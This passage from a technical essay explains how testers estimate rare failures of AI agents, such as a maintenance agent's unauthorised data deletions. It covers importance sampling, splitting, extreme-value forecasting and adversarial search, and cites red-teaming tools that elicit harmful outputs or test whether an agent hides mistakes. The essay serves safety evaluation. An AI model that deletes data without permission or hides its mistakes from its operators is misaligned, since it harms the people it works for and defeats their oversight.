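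None of this measures unauthorised deletions, which probably depend more on what the agent is doing than on how long it has worked. Suppose the probability of a deletion is one in a million at each of the first 150 calls, and one in 10,000 at each of the last 50, when the agent works on the database. Tests that stop after 100 calls would show a rate of 1 in 10,000. Doubling that for a full run would give 2 in 10,000, but the true rate is about 5 in 1,000. Testers avoid this error by sampling complete runs, since the rule of three requires no assumption about what happens within a run.

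### Repeated runs of the same ticket

The rule of three assumes that runs are independent draws, but repeated runs of the same ticket are not. Suppose the testers choose 300 tickets at random, run each 100 times and see no failures. The rule applied to all 30,000 runs gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the failure rate. But if the agent always fails on 1% of tickets and never on the others, a sample of 300 has a 5% chance of including none of the failing tickets. The testers can therefore rule out only failure rates above 1 in 100.

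Real agents fall somewhere between always and never failing on a given ticket. Zhao reports a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. Independence would have predicted about 60%. A standard correction for such similarity is

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs per ticket and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same ticket. With ten runs per ticket and a correlation of 0.5, 30,000 runs are worth about 5,500. The testers can't estimate ρ for deletions if they haven't seen any, and the correlation for ordinary task success may be quite different. The safe assumption is that the sample size is the number of different tickets.

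This limits the company more than the cost of computing does. It has 3,000 usable past tickets, just enough for a bound of 1 in 1,000 if it runs each ticket once and sees no failures. Running each ticket ten times would not safely give a bound of 1 in 10,000. Similar tickets from the same project reduce the effective sample size further. A language model could write more tickets, but the bound would then apply to the mix of tickets that the model produces.

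### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Repeated runs do show how failures are distributed among tickets, which may help to predict failures in a larger deployment. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea for single queries to a model. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a response to it shows a given unwanted behaviour. A query that has produced only safe answers so far may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000.

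The method estimates this probability p for each query in a test set and converts it to a score, −ln(−ln p). It then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line:

ln(1/n) = a × score + b

Here the score is the level that one query in n exceeds, and a and b are fitted constants. Extending the line to a larger n forecasts the score of the worst query in a deployment of that size. The form comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the maximum of a large sample behaves.

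As a simplified example, suppose that one in 100 of the company's tickets has a failure probability p of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has at least 1%. The values of −ln p at these thresholds are 6.9 and 4.6, so −ln p shrinks by a factor of 1.5 for each tenfold increase in tickets. Extending the pattern gives 3.1 for one ticket in 10,000 and 2.0 for one in 100,000, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 5% and 13%. The company would expect the worst of 100,000 tickets to fail about one time in eight, although no ticket in its sample failed nearly that often.

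Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, up to 900 times as many. For requests designed to elicit information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The simpler method also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the straight-line method.

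Forecasts for multiple-choice questions about seeking power or resisting shutdown were much closer, with an average error of 0.05 in the probability itself. But Jones and colleagues caution that these answers may not reflect how a model behaves in more open-ended situations.

Even for single queries, the method's line depends on just ten scores, so another random test set can give a noticeably different line. Jones and colleagues also assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They leave uncertainty estimates to future work, so the method gives a forecast without a confidence level, whereas the rule of three gives a bound.

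Testing agents over many steps also requires more sampling. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues could calculate the probability of a particular answer directly from the model, without sampling. A maintenance agent can reach the same deletion through countless trajectories, so testers have to run each ticket repeatedly and count the deletions. Measuring a failure probability near 1 in 1,000 even roughly takes several thousand runs. At 3,000 runs each, 1,000 tickets would take 3 million runs, a hundred times the number needed for a bound of 1 in 10,000. Testers could save some of these runs by stopping early on tickets that seem safe, as Jones and colleagues suggest for queries, but a ticket with no failures has no usable score, and testers need ten tickets with usable scores.

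The straight line may also miss failures whose cause doesn't appear in the sample. The ten worst tickets in the sample might all involve ambiguous requests, while the worst ticket in a year's work combines a live database, a missing backup and an incorrect note the agent wrote 150 calls earlier. If no sampled run contained that combination, the ten scores carry no information about it.

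## Estimating rare failures with importance sampling and splitting

With importance sampling, testers who suspect a dangerous combination can set it up far more often than it occurs in use, then weight each run to correct the result. This has cut the number of driving tests needed by a factor of 1,000 or more. Splitting leaves the probabilities unchanged but copies the runs that look closer to a failure, so more of the computing goes into them. Both methods can produce a failure rate that is far too low, without any sign of the error in the results.

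### The estimator and its variance

Write p(τ) for the probability of a trajectory τ in real use, and let Φ(τ) be 1 if the trajectory contains the failure and 0 if it doesn't. The failure rate is the sum over all trajectories:

μ = Σ p(τ) Φ(τ)

Now choose an altered distribution q, the proposal, and multiply and divide each term by q(τ):

μ = Σ q(τ) × [p(τ) / q(τ)] × Φ(τ)

The ratio p(τ)/q(τ) is the importance weight. The second sum is an average over trajectories drawn from the proposal q, so testers can estimate it by drawing n runs from q, adding up the weights of the runs that fail, and dividing by n. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, as long as q can produce every failing trajectory that real use can produce.

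In the running example, one ticket in 5,000 is a migration with a configuration file that points to the live database. Suppose the agent destroys data in a fifth of these runs and never in any others, so μ is 4 in 100,000. The testers use a proposal in which half the tickets are of this dangerous kind. Each dangerous run gets a weight of (1/5,000) / (1/2) = 0.0004, and every other run gets a weight of about 2. Out of 900 runs, about 450 are dangerous and about 90 fail, which gives an estimate of 90 × 0.0004 / 900, or 4 in 100,000.

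Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of such an estimate into two parts:

variance = (μ² / n) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the proposal's runs that fail, and D, a chi-square divergence, measures how unevenly the proposal represents the different ways of failing. D is zero if the proposal makes every failing trajectory more common by the same factor. In the example, r is 0.1 and D is 0, so the bracket equals 9, and 900 runs give a standard error of 10% of the true rate. Plain sampling would need about 2.5 million runs for the same precision.

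The ideal proposal has r = 1 and D = 0. It produces only failures, in the same proportions as in use, and a single run would give the exact answer. But constructing it requires already knowing μ, so practical methods try to approximate it.

### Altering the surroundings at critical moments

A proposal can change any source of chance in a test, including events during the run. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, show a large practical advantage of changing only events outside the system under test. The probability of a trajectory is a product of many factors: the system's choice at each step, the response of the environment and the disturbances, such as a gust of wind or a sensor error. If testers alter only the disturbances, all the other factors are the same in p and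 q and cancel. The weight is then

w = product over all steps of (real probability of the disturbance / altered probability)

The testers need to know how often each disturbance occurs but nothing about the inside of the system they are testing.

Feng, Sun and colleagues applied this approach to traffic in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*. The disturbances were the moves of the surrounding cars, which normally behaved as human drivers do in recorded traffic. Every tenth of a second, a criticality measure estimated whether a crash was possible within about a second. At critical moments, a neural network set the probability that the most dangerous nearby car would make a hostile move, such as cutting in. The rest of the traffic drove normally at those moments, and all the surrounding cars did at other times.

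The network was hard to train because crashes were so rare that almost none of the data contained information about them. Feng and colleagues discarded the non-critical moments and joined the remaining ones together. In one experiment, this removed 99.3% of the time steps.

| Test | Plain sampling | Altered traffic | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million tests | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
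| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
| Simulated roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370-fold |
| Real car on a motorway test track, virtual traffic | 25 million | 156 | 160,000-fold |

All these figures are for a margin of error of 30% either way. The plain-sampling figure for the real car is a calculation, because nobody could run 25 million tests on a track.

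The 400 m case shows how much uneven weights can reduce the benefit of altering the traffic. The altered traffic raised the crash rate about 20,000-fold, from 1 in 6.3 million tests to 1 in 312, but it cut the number of tests needed only 2,100-fold. Plain sampling reaches the required precision after about 30 crashes. If all the crashes in the altered traffic had carried the same weight, 30 would have been enough there too, which would have taken about 9,400 tests. Because some crashes counted for much more than others, it took 91,000 tests on average.

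The 25 km drives are the most relevant to long agent runs. At 30 m/s, such a drive lasts about 14 minutes, or 8,300 steps of a tenth of a second. Feng and colleagues' method skipped 99.76% of these steps, which would leave roughly 20 critical ones per drive. The importance weight of a long drive therefore depends on the few steps where the method altered the sampling, regardless of how many ordinary steps the drive contains.

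### The cost of length

Without a way to pick out critical steps, importance sampling breaks down quickly. Suppose the maintenance agent's tools give false output in 2% of calls, and the testers raise this to 20%. Each altered call multiplies the run's weight by 0.1 if the output is false and by 1.225 if it is true. After many calls, a few runs have enormous weights and the rest count for almost nothing. Statisticians call this weight degeneracy and describe it by the effective share of the samples:

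effective share = (sum of weights)² / (number of runs × sum of squared weights)

If the share is 10%, 1,000 weighted runs are about as informative as 100 equally weighted ones. The expected share is 83% when the testers alter one call, 40% when they alter five, and about 1 in 10^16 when they alter all 200.

A more general formula is useful for judging other proposals. Suppose the logarithm of the weight changes by an independent random amount at each step, with a standard deviation of s. After T steps, the logarithm has a variance of Ts² and is roughly normally distributed, which gives

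effective share = exp(−T s²)

| Altered steps | s = 0.1 | s = 0.2 | s = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 45% | 17% |
| 50 | 61% | 14% | 1.1% |
| 200 | 14% | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 66 million |

An s of 0.3 means that a typical step changes the weight by about a third, which is mild. Even with an s of 0.1, a run of 2,000 altered steps has an effective share of about 1 in 500 million.

These shares describe all the runs together, but the accuracy of a failure rate depends on the weights of the failing runs, where the same problem occurs. Chatterjee and Diaconis showed that the number of samples needed is roughly e^K, where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far the proposal is from the true distribution of failures. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) makes this result more exact. At K = 5 testers need about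 150 samples, and at K = 20 about 485 million. If each extra step adds a little to K, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with their length.

A good proposal can avoid this if failures have a simple structure. In *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals*, Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) tested simulated systems with up to 202 random inputs, including a fighter jet pulling out of a dive while its sensors drift. They restricted their proposals to combinations of a few main directions of change, reasoning that a system usually has far fewer ways of failing than it has inputs. These proposals gave the most accurate failure rate on all five test problems. The jet could fail in only two ways, by hitting the ground or by stalling. An agent with a command line can destroy data in many more ways, and its inputs are mostly text, which has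 no such directions.

### Estimators for language models

With language models, testers can also use the randomness in the model's output. These models generate text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually sample each token at random according to calculated probabilities. The available estimators differ in what they treat as random.

In *Estimating the probabilities of rare outputs in language models*, Wu and Hilton (2025) vary the input to estimate how often a random input makes a particular token the model's most likely next one. According to Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, searches over inputs often find no example for the rarest tokens and so estimate their probability as exactly zero. Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output.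 This produces fewer zero estimates, but it draws activations from a fitted distribution, and any mismatch with the real distribution biases the result.

The other methods fix the input and vary the output, which is closer to estimating how often an agent fails on a given ticket. In *Estimating tail risks in language model output distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) build a proposal distribution by shifting the model's activations. Yang and colleagues report that this reduced the number of samples needed 10- to 20-fold for harmful outputs with probabilities around 1 in 10,000, but that it first requires examples of the harmful behaviour. In *Rare event analysis of large language models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) cut an output at a random point, regenerate the rest and favour higher-scoring results.

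#### Iterative Unalignment

Yang and colleagues use a second copy of the model as the proposal. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, changes the copy's parameters until it produces the failure often. Every token in an output has an exact probability under both models, so the importance weight is the product, over all tokens, of the original model's probability divided by the copy's.

Each round of training begins with 128 outputs from the current copy. At first almost none of them contain the failure, so a yes-or-no verdict provides no useful training signal. Yang and colleagues therefore add a surrogate, a score that rises as failure becomes more likely, even among outputs that don't fail. If the failure is the appearance of a certain token, the surrogate is the log probability that the copy gives that token, averaged over positions.

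Pushing up the surrogate alone would teach the copy one easy way of producing the token and neglect the others. A second term, the regulariser, counteracts this. At every position it compares the copy's probabilities for all possible next tokens with the original model's, and it penalises the difference. The training maximises

average of [surrogate − λ × regulariser]

over the 128 outputs. The method adjusts λ as it goes. When a few outputs carry most of the importance weight, λ rises and holds the copy closer to the original. When the weights are more even than they need to be, λ falls. After 300 rounds, the training stops, and fresh outputs from the finished copy provide the estimate.

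The surrogate can safely be too broad. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and then issuing a destructive command, Yang and colleagues suggest that a signal for the command alone could work. In some of the copy's outputs the agent would then lack the permissions, so those outputs would count as non-failures, which wastes samples but doesn't distort the result. A surrogate that is too narrow is worse. If testers of the maintenance agent used a signal only for explicit delete commands, the copy might rarely overwrite records or schedule a clean-up job for midnight, and the regulariser could not bring those failures back.

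Yang and colleagues tested the method on 319 combinations of model, output length and event, some with probabilities near one in a billion. To check the estimates against true rates, they used a shortcut that works for single tokens but not for events such as a deleted database. Along each ordinary output, they added up the probability that the token would come next, stopping once it had appeared. The average of these sums equals the true rate even if the token never appears, so they could measure a probability of 4 in a billion to within 1% using about a million outputs.

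The table shows how many outputs GPT-2 Small, a model with about 120 million parameters, had to produce for 95% of the estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value. The last column also accounts for training the copy.

| Event | Output length | True rate | Plain sampling | Iterative Unalignment | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 10 tokens | 1–10 in 100 million | 87 million | 349 | 1,750-fold |
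| One token | 50 tokens | 1–10 in 100 million | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |
| Three tokens in a set order | 10 tokens | 1.3 in a million | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| Three tokens in any order | 10 tokens | 3.7 in a million | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11-fold |

For the 50-token outputs, this meant about 37 minutes on one graphics processor instead of an estimated 25 days. For rare single tokens, the saving stayed above 800-fold at every accuracy level Yang and colleagues plotted.

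The savings for three-token events are the best of five events in each group. They are lower than for single tokens partly because three-token events are more common, so plain sampling needs fewer outputs to find them. But the method also needed 3 to 12 times as many outputs as it did for single tokens at the same output length, even though the events were easier to find. For six of the ten three-token events, training the copy took more compute than it saved. An agent's failure is more like these events than like a single token, since it typically combines a wrong belief, access to the live database and a destructive command.

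An error of a factor of ten also matters more when the estimate is close to the limit. If the company's limit is 1 in 1,000 and the estimate is 1 in 5,000, the true rate could be 1 in 500, which is over the limit. The estimate would have to be below about 1 in 10,000 for the true rate to stay under the limit despite such an error.

The main doubt is whether the method works on long outputs. It worked well on outputs of 10 to 50 tokens, so its regulariser evidently kept the weights under control over that range, but 50 tokens is only a couple of sentences. If each of the maintenance agent's 200 calls takes 100 tokens, a run has 20,000. By the formula above, an effective share of 14% would then require s to be at most 0.01 per token, so the copy would have to behave almost exactly like the original nearly all the time. There is a similar doubt about model size. The larger of the two models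 had 2.6 billion parameters, and Yang and colleagues tested it only on 10-token outputs, where it needed about four times as many samples as GPT-2 Small.

In a direct comparison, the method of Dorman and colleagues used somewhat more computing than Iterative Unalignment used to make an estimate from 128 outputs. It did well on events with probabilities of 6 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, but found no instances of three rarer events. Because it changes one output at a time, it may never reach a failure that is quite different from the outputs it has already produced.

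### Splitting

Splitting avoids altered probabilities altogether. Suppose the agent has to pass three stages to destroy data. In one run out of 50 it connects to the live database with permission to write. From there, it issues an unauthorised deletion in one case out of 40, and in one out of 50 of those cases no other copy of the data exists. The failure rate is

1/50 × 1/40 × 1/50 = 1 in 100,000

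The testers run the agent 5,000 times and save the roughly 100 runs that reach the first stage. They start 5,000 continuations from those, save the ones that reach the second stage, and start another 5,000 from those. If the continuations were independent, these 15,000 runs would estimate the failure rate with a relative standard error of about 17%. Plain sampling would need 3.6 million runs to match that. The true error is larger because the continuations aren't fully independent, since all the second-stage runs descend from the same 100 or so situations.

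Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a more flexible version. They generate many outputs in parallel and pause them at checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they group the unfinished outputs by how likely each seems to end in the failure. They then copy outputs in small groups and drop some from large ones, so that every group has about the same number.

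Each run has a weight, which is its share of the total probability, and copying a run divides its weight among the copies. Suppose the maintenance company pauses 100 runs at call 100, each with a weight of 0.01. In 98 of them the agent hasn't touched a database, and in 2 it is halfway through migrating a live database. The company draws 50 runs from each group, with repetition. Each run drawn from the large group gets a weight of 0.98/50 = 0.0196, and each run drawn from the small group gets 0.02/50 = 0.0004. If five of the migration runs end in destroyed data and none of the others do, the estimated probability of destroyed data is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002, or 2 in 1,000.

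This estimate is unbiased however the testers form the groups, because a run's copies together carry, on average, the weight the run had before. A run with a tenth of its group's weight, for example, receives a tenth of the copies on average. Poor grouping does make individual estimates less reliable. The best groups contain runs with the same chance of failing later.

The gains so far are small. In the main experiment, a model with 33 million parameters wrote children's stories, and the rare event was a story that a classifier rated as highly toxic, which had a probability of about 1 in 80,000. With the best grouping, which used the model's internal activations early in the story and the toxicity score later, splitting was 2.16 times as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by the score alone was only 0.38 times as efficient as plain sampling, because the first few words rarely show whether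 a story will turn toxic. Random grouping was 0.18 times as efficient.

Even the best version gave estimates that varied widely. Over 40 repetitions, they averaged 1.3 in 100,000, with a standard deviation of 2 in 100,000. The average was only 4% above the reference value, but the reference could easily be wrong by a quarter, because it came from about a million ordinary stories, of which only about 13 can have been toxic.

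Liu and colleagues also tested requests for harmful content on two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In the three categories for which they give the main results, splitting with activations came within 14% to 26% of the reference values, closer than two methods that learn a proposal. These events had probabilities between 1 in 26 and 1 in 400, so plain sampling could easily have measured them.

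Another advantage of splitting is that its runs can still give accurate estimates if the definition of failure later broadens. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after completing the runs, so that more stories counted as failures, and recalculated the rates from the same samples. At the lowest threshold, most of the splitting estimates were within about 2% of the reference. Those of the two proposal-based methods were about 60% too low, because the proposals had concentrated on the original failures and rarely produced the newly included ones. If the maintenance company later decides to count reversible deletions too, it could reuse its splitting runs in the same way.

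### Missing a route to failure

Importance sampling is most dangerous when the proposal makes one kind of failure common and leaves out another. Suppose half the tickets in the proposal are dangerous migrations, as before, but the agent also destroys data on 1 in 10,000 ordinary tickets, for a reason nobody has thought of. The true failure rate is then 14 in 100,000 instead of 4.

The testers' 900 runs include about 450 ordinary tickets, so they have a 96% chance of missing the other failure. They then report about 4 in 100,000, with a standard error of 10%, and for some time more runs make this figure look steadier. In the remaining 4% of cases, one ordinary run fails. That run has a weight of about 2, so it adds about 2/900 to the estimate and raises it to about 16 times the true rate. The estimator is unbiased only because rare, large overestimates balance many underestimates.

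The effective share doesn't reveal the problem, because testers calculate it from the weights they have seen. If the proposal makes some failures less common than they are in use, those failures have the largest weights and are the least likely to appear. This is why, according to Yang and colleagues, testers can't certify from the observed weights alone that a proposal covers every route.

Some common measures of accuracy favour estimates that are too low. When the squared relative error is averaged over repeated estimates, an estimate of zero adds 1 to the total and an estimate ten times too high adds 81. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, the event with the worst estimates, most of them far too low, showed the largest improvement by this measure. They switched to measuring error in factors of ten, so that a tenfold underestimate counts as much as a tenfold overestimate.

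Feng and colleagues met the same problem in training. In one variant, they trained the hostile traffic only on drives that it had generated itself. Crashes became more frequent during training, as intended, but the finished test environment underestimated the car's crash rate. Their analysis showed that the best training data come largely from situations the current proposal seldom produces. The proposal's own drives contain few of those situations, so training only on those drives doesn't reveal what the proposal is missing. When Feng and colleagues instead collected the training data with a fixed policy, the estimates matched those from ordinary traffic.

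Splitting can also lose a route to failure. If one of the 98 runs that haven't touched a database contains a false note about `customers_archive`, it looks the same as the other 97, and the testers will probably leave it out when they draw their 50. If they do draw it, it carries about twice its earlier weight. The estimate is still correct on average, but most repetitions of the procedure miss the failure.

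One safeguard is to include enough runs from the real distribution and to bound the unknown failures separately. The 450 ordinary tickets partly do this, but by the rule of three, 450 clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 150. To reach the company's limit of 1 in 1,000, the testers would need about 3,000 clean runs on ordinary tickets, as many as without importance sampling. The method saves runs only when measuring a danger that the testers already suspect.

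### What an agent evaluation would need

The methods make different demands on the testers.

| Method | Known probabilities | Access to the model | Restorable environment | Progress signal | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered mix of tickets | How often each kind of ticket occurs | None | No | No | No |
| Altered events during the run (Feng and colleagues, Delecki and colleagues) | How often each event occurs in each situation | None | No | For training the proposal | Needed in long runs |
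| Altered model (Yang and colleagues) | Probability of every token under both models | Parameters | No | Yes, in a form usable for training | Probably needed in long runs |
| Splitting (Liu and colleagues) | None | None, though activations help | Yes | Yes | Useful for placing checkpoints |

Probabilities are easiest to obtain for the mix of tickets, if the company's logs record the right conditions. Any error in them carries over to the estimated failure rate. If the testers assume that dangerous migrations make up one ticket in 5,000 and the actual share is one in 1,000, the true failure rate is five times the estimate. Probabilities for events during a run are harder to obtain, because the testers would have to know how often a tool gives false output in each kind of situation, and few companies have reason to record that.

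A developer can change its own model's parameters and read the probability of every token, but a company that rents the model over the internet usually can't. Testers who alter the model don't need to know the probabilities of the tools' responses. These cancel from the weight if the tools respond in the same way to the same commands, just as the tested system's probabilities cancel when testers alter only its surroundings.

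Splitting requires testers to copy a paused run completely, as they would to start a segment from a saved situation. They can copy an outside service or a colleague's replies only if they simulate them.

Progress toward a failure is easy to measure in traffic, where the time to collision falls continuously as two cars approach each other. Testers of the maintenance agent would have only a few rough levels: the agent has write access to a live database, it has prepared a command that deletes records, or the command affects data without a backup. These levels work for failures that build up visibly, but they don't register a failure that starts with a false note written 150 calls before the deletion until almost the end.

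Identifying the critical steps is a similar problem. A program can recognise the calls that write to a database, and testers could alter only those. But the call at which the agent misreads a list of tables looks like any other call that reads a file. Feng and colleagues' criticality measure covers about the next second of driving, which is enough for most crashes, but no comparable measure exists for a mistake that takes effect 150 calls later.

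The company could start by combining an altered mix of tickets with splitting, since neither requires access to the model. It would draw dangerous migrations half of the time, save a copy of each run just before the first write to a live database, and continue the run from that copy 20 times. A failure in one continuation would count for 0.0004/20, or 0.00002. The resulting estimate is unbiased if the ticket frequencies are right and the saved copies are exact. The language-model experiments described here offer little guidance on how much the estimates would vary, because they measured text output from models that had no tools or database to change.

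## Searching deliberately for failures

Testers who only want to know whether the agent can fail, not how often, can search for failures by any method that works, because they don't need the probabilities that importance sampling and splitting track. One confirmed case refutes the claim that the agent never deletes data without authorisation. A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because the agent may be sound or the search may have been poor.

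### Turning a requirement into a score

Falsification starts from a requirement that a program can check in every run. In *Addressing the IEEE AV Test Challenge with Scenic and VerifAI*, Viswanadha, Indaheng and colleagues (2021) tested Apollo, an openly available autopilot, in simulated traffic. One requirement was that Apollo's car always stay at least 5 m from every other vehicle, measured between their centres. Like Iterative Unalignment, falsification needs a score that also ranks the runs without a failure. For this requirement, a natural score is

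score = smallest distance during the run − 5 m

A run in which the cars get no closer than 9 m scores 4, one in which they get as close as 5.5 m scores 0.5, and a negative score is a violation. The optimiser chooses a concrete scenario, the simulator runs it, and the optimiser uses the score to choose another that is expected to score lower. The search stops at the first negative score or when its budget runs out, but testers who want several different failures let it continue after the first.

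Optimisers differ in how much they rely on earlier scores. Viswanadha and colleagues compared one that ignores them and spreads its tests evenly over the parameter ranges with a multi-armed bandit. The bandit divides its tests between areas it has rarely tested and areas that have already produced bad scores. Each method had 30 minutes per scenario type, enough for 51 to 76 runs.

When an oncoming car strayed into Apollo's lane, Apollo broke the distance requirement in 47 of the bandit's 53 runs and 30 of the even spread's 76. When Apollo turned left at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, it broke the requirement in 5 of the even spread's 60 runs but in none of the bandit's 58, so a tester who used only the bandit would have missed failures that were fairly common. If about a twelfth of the parameter space led to violations, 58 random runs would have had less than a 1% chance of missing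 them all. The bandit had concentrated its runs elsewhere, and its largest untested gap was almost four times as wide as the even spread's. Viswanadha and colleagues suspect that the bandit had too few runs to work properly.

### A learned adversary

Falsification may return a failure so improbable that nobody needs to fix it. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failures instead. Researchers first applied it to an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) adapted it to cars. A separate program, the adversary, controls disturbances such as sensor errors and learns by trial and reward which ones lead to a crash.

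Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, used it on a commercial planner, the software that decides how an automated truck moves. A car cut in ahead of the truck, and at every time step the adversary shifted the position where the truck perceived that car. Its reward had three parts:

- at each step, log p(a), where p(a) is the probability of the shift a under an assumed model of sensor noise
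- at the end of a run with a collision, 0
- at the end of a run without one, −α − c × (smallest distance to the nearest vehicle)

Improbable shifts lower the total, so the adversary favors ordinary-looking errors. The constants α and c penalize a run without a collision heavily enough that the adversary will use some improbable shifts to cause a collision. The distance term gives partial credit for a near miss, as the score in falsification does.

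Diffusion-based failure sampling generates a whole sequence of sensor errors at once. It uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic data in small steps, as many image generators do. Warner and colleagues began with 500 ordinary error sequences, ran them all and kept the 30% that brought the truck closest to another vehicle. They trained the model on those, drew new sequences from it and repeated the selection. Because the model learns a distribution of dangerous sequences, it can retain several ways of crashing, whereas an adversary that finds one reliable way may keep repeating it.

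After 1,000 training runs for each of the two methods, the results were:

| Method | Test runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the errors | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 2,000 | 0 | – | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

The adversary took few resources to run and almost always succeeded, but its roughly 280 collisions followed a similar pattern, so they are closer to one discovery than to 280. The pattern carried over to new starting conditions. When Warner and colleagues moved the cut-in 5 m closer or further away, every run ended in a collision.

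The diffusion method's collisions were more varied and far more probable. Taken literally, a difference of 1,379 in the logarithm is a factor of about 10^599, although the length of the runs also affects these sums. In four of the method's nine collisions, the truck could not physically have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Warner and colleagues attributed the other five to the planner. Testers of the maintenance agent would also have to separate failures the agent could have avoided from those it could not, because no agent can avoid deleting data if a tool deletes a table when the agent only asked to list it.

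How many failures a search finds also depends on its settings. The learning rate, for example, controls how strongly each result changes the adversary. In trials with 300 training runs, the adversary caused collisions in 96% of runs at the default rate, but in only 3% at a rate about three times higher or six times lower.

### What the noise model assumes

Warner and colleagues assumed the truck's sensor errors rather than measuring them. They modelled the errors as random and centred on zero, with a standard deviation along the road of 1 m plus 2 cm for every metre of distance, or 2 m for a car 50 m ahead. They treat this as an upper bound, so a truck whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe as the simulated one.

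The collision percentages in the table are shares of runs that the methods steered towards collisions, so they don't measure how often the truck would collide on a real road. Turning them into a rate would require importance weights. Even the 2,000 clean runs only put an upper bound of about 1 in 670 on the collision rate, for this cut-in and this noise model.

The model also determines which failures count as likely. The reward adds up log p(a) step by step, as if each error were independent of the last. A constant error of two standard deviations over 100 steps would lower the total by 200, making that sequence about 10^87 times less probable than one with no error. But a badly mounted sensor could produce exactly this constant error. The specification limits the size of the errors but not how long they last, so the search may score a realistic failure as practically impossible.

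Testers can easily make the same mistake with an agent. If they assume that each tool call has an independent 2% chance of returning false output, they will calculate a probability of about 10^−34 for 20 false outputs in a row. But a tool that has lost its connection and keeps returning an old result will produce such a run every time.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation as Evolution*, instead learned the model of normal behaviour from recorded traffic. They steered a diffusion model of the surrounding vehicles towards collisions and penalised departures from the recorded patterns. This improved collision discovery by 9% on one set of recordings and by up to 21% on another, compared with the best earlier methods. They then trained the automated car on the failures they had found, which made it more robust. However, a second search by the same method is weaker evidence, because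 the training targeted the failures that this method finds. A developer who fixes an agent this way should therefore reserve at least one search method for testing.

### Language models as searchers

Some researchers have applied adaptive stress testing to language models almost unchanged. *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations* (2025) uses a tree search over sensor settings and prompt wordings to find combinations that make a language model crash a simulated car or act with high uncertainty.

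More often, a language model conducts the search. Anthropic released an open-source tool for this, Petri, in October 2025. Researchers write a short instruction for each scenario, such as one to test whether the agent hides a mistake from its employer. An auditor model plays the users and simulates the tools in a conversation with the agent, and a judge model scores the transcript. The auditor can rewind the conversation and try another continuation. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

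A companion tool, *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), examines one named behaviour in depth. One model works out what the behaviour would look like, writes many scenarios that might elicit it and plays them out with the agent. A judge then scores each transcript. The result is the share of scenarios that elicited the behaviour, and does not measure how often the agent fails in use.

*Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that by default the auditor invents files, replies and tool outputs differently in every run, so repetitions of a scenario aren't really comparable. An add-on called Dish places a coding agent in its real software, with its real instructions and tools, but according to *Improving audit realism with inference time compute*, the auditor still writes the tools' responses. An auditor simulating a database might respond as if a table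 the agent deleted 50 calls earlier still existed. The maintenance company should therefore connect the agent to its own simulated databases and let the auditor write only the tickets and the messages from colleagues.

Searches over individual prompts also tend to find elaborate wordings that no user would type. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead searches over categories of ordinary requests. One model proposes a category, a second writes several requests in that category, the tested model answers them, and a scoring model rates how badly each answer violates a given principle. The average rating is the category's score. In one version, the optimiser changes only the model that proposes categories, so the requests stay natural.

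One category this approach found was requests for numbered lists of prison survival tools with brief descriptions. GPT-4.1 Mini answered some of them by recommending improvised blades and lockpicks. This is the nearest equivalent to a likely failure in driving, because another user could plausibly send a similar request. For the maintenance agent, a category might be tickets that ask it to tidy up test data in projects where a table of real customers has "test" in its name.

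### One search loop in detail

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaT²*, test customer service agents from the outside, seeing only the conversation. One of their agents works for an airline that requires all flights in a reservation to have the same cabin class. The loop proceeds as follows:

1. A model plays the customer in 24 exploratory conversations.
2. A model extracts rules from the agent's replies, each with a condition and an expected behaviour. One rule is that a reservation with several flights must keep them all in the same class.
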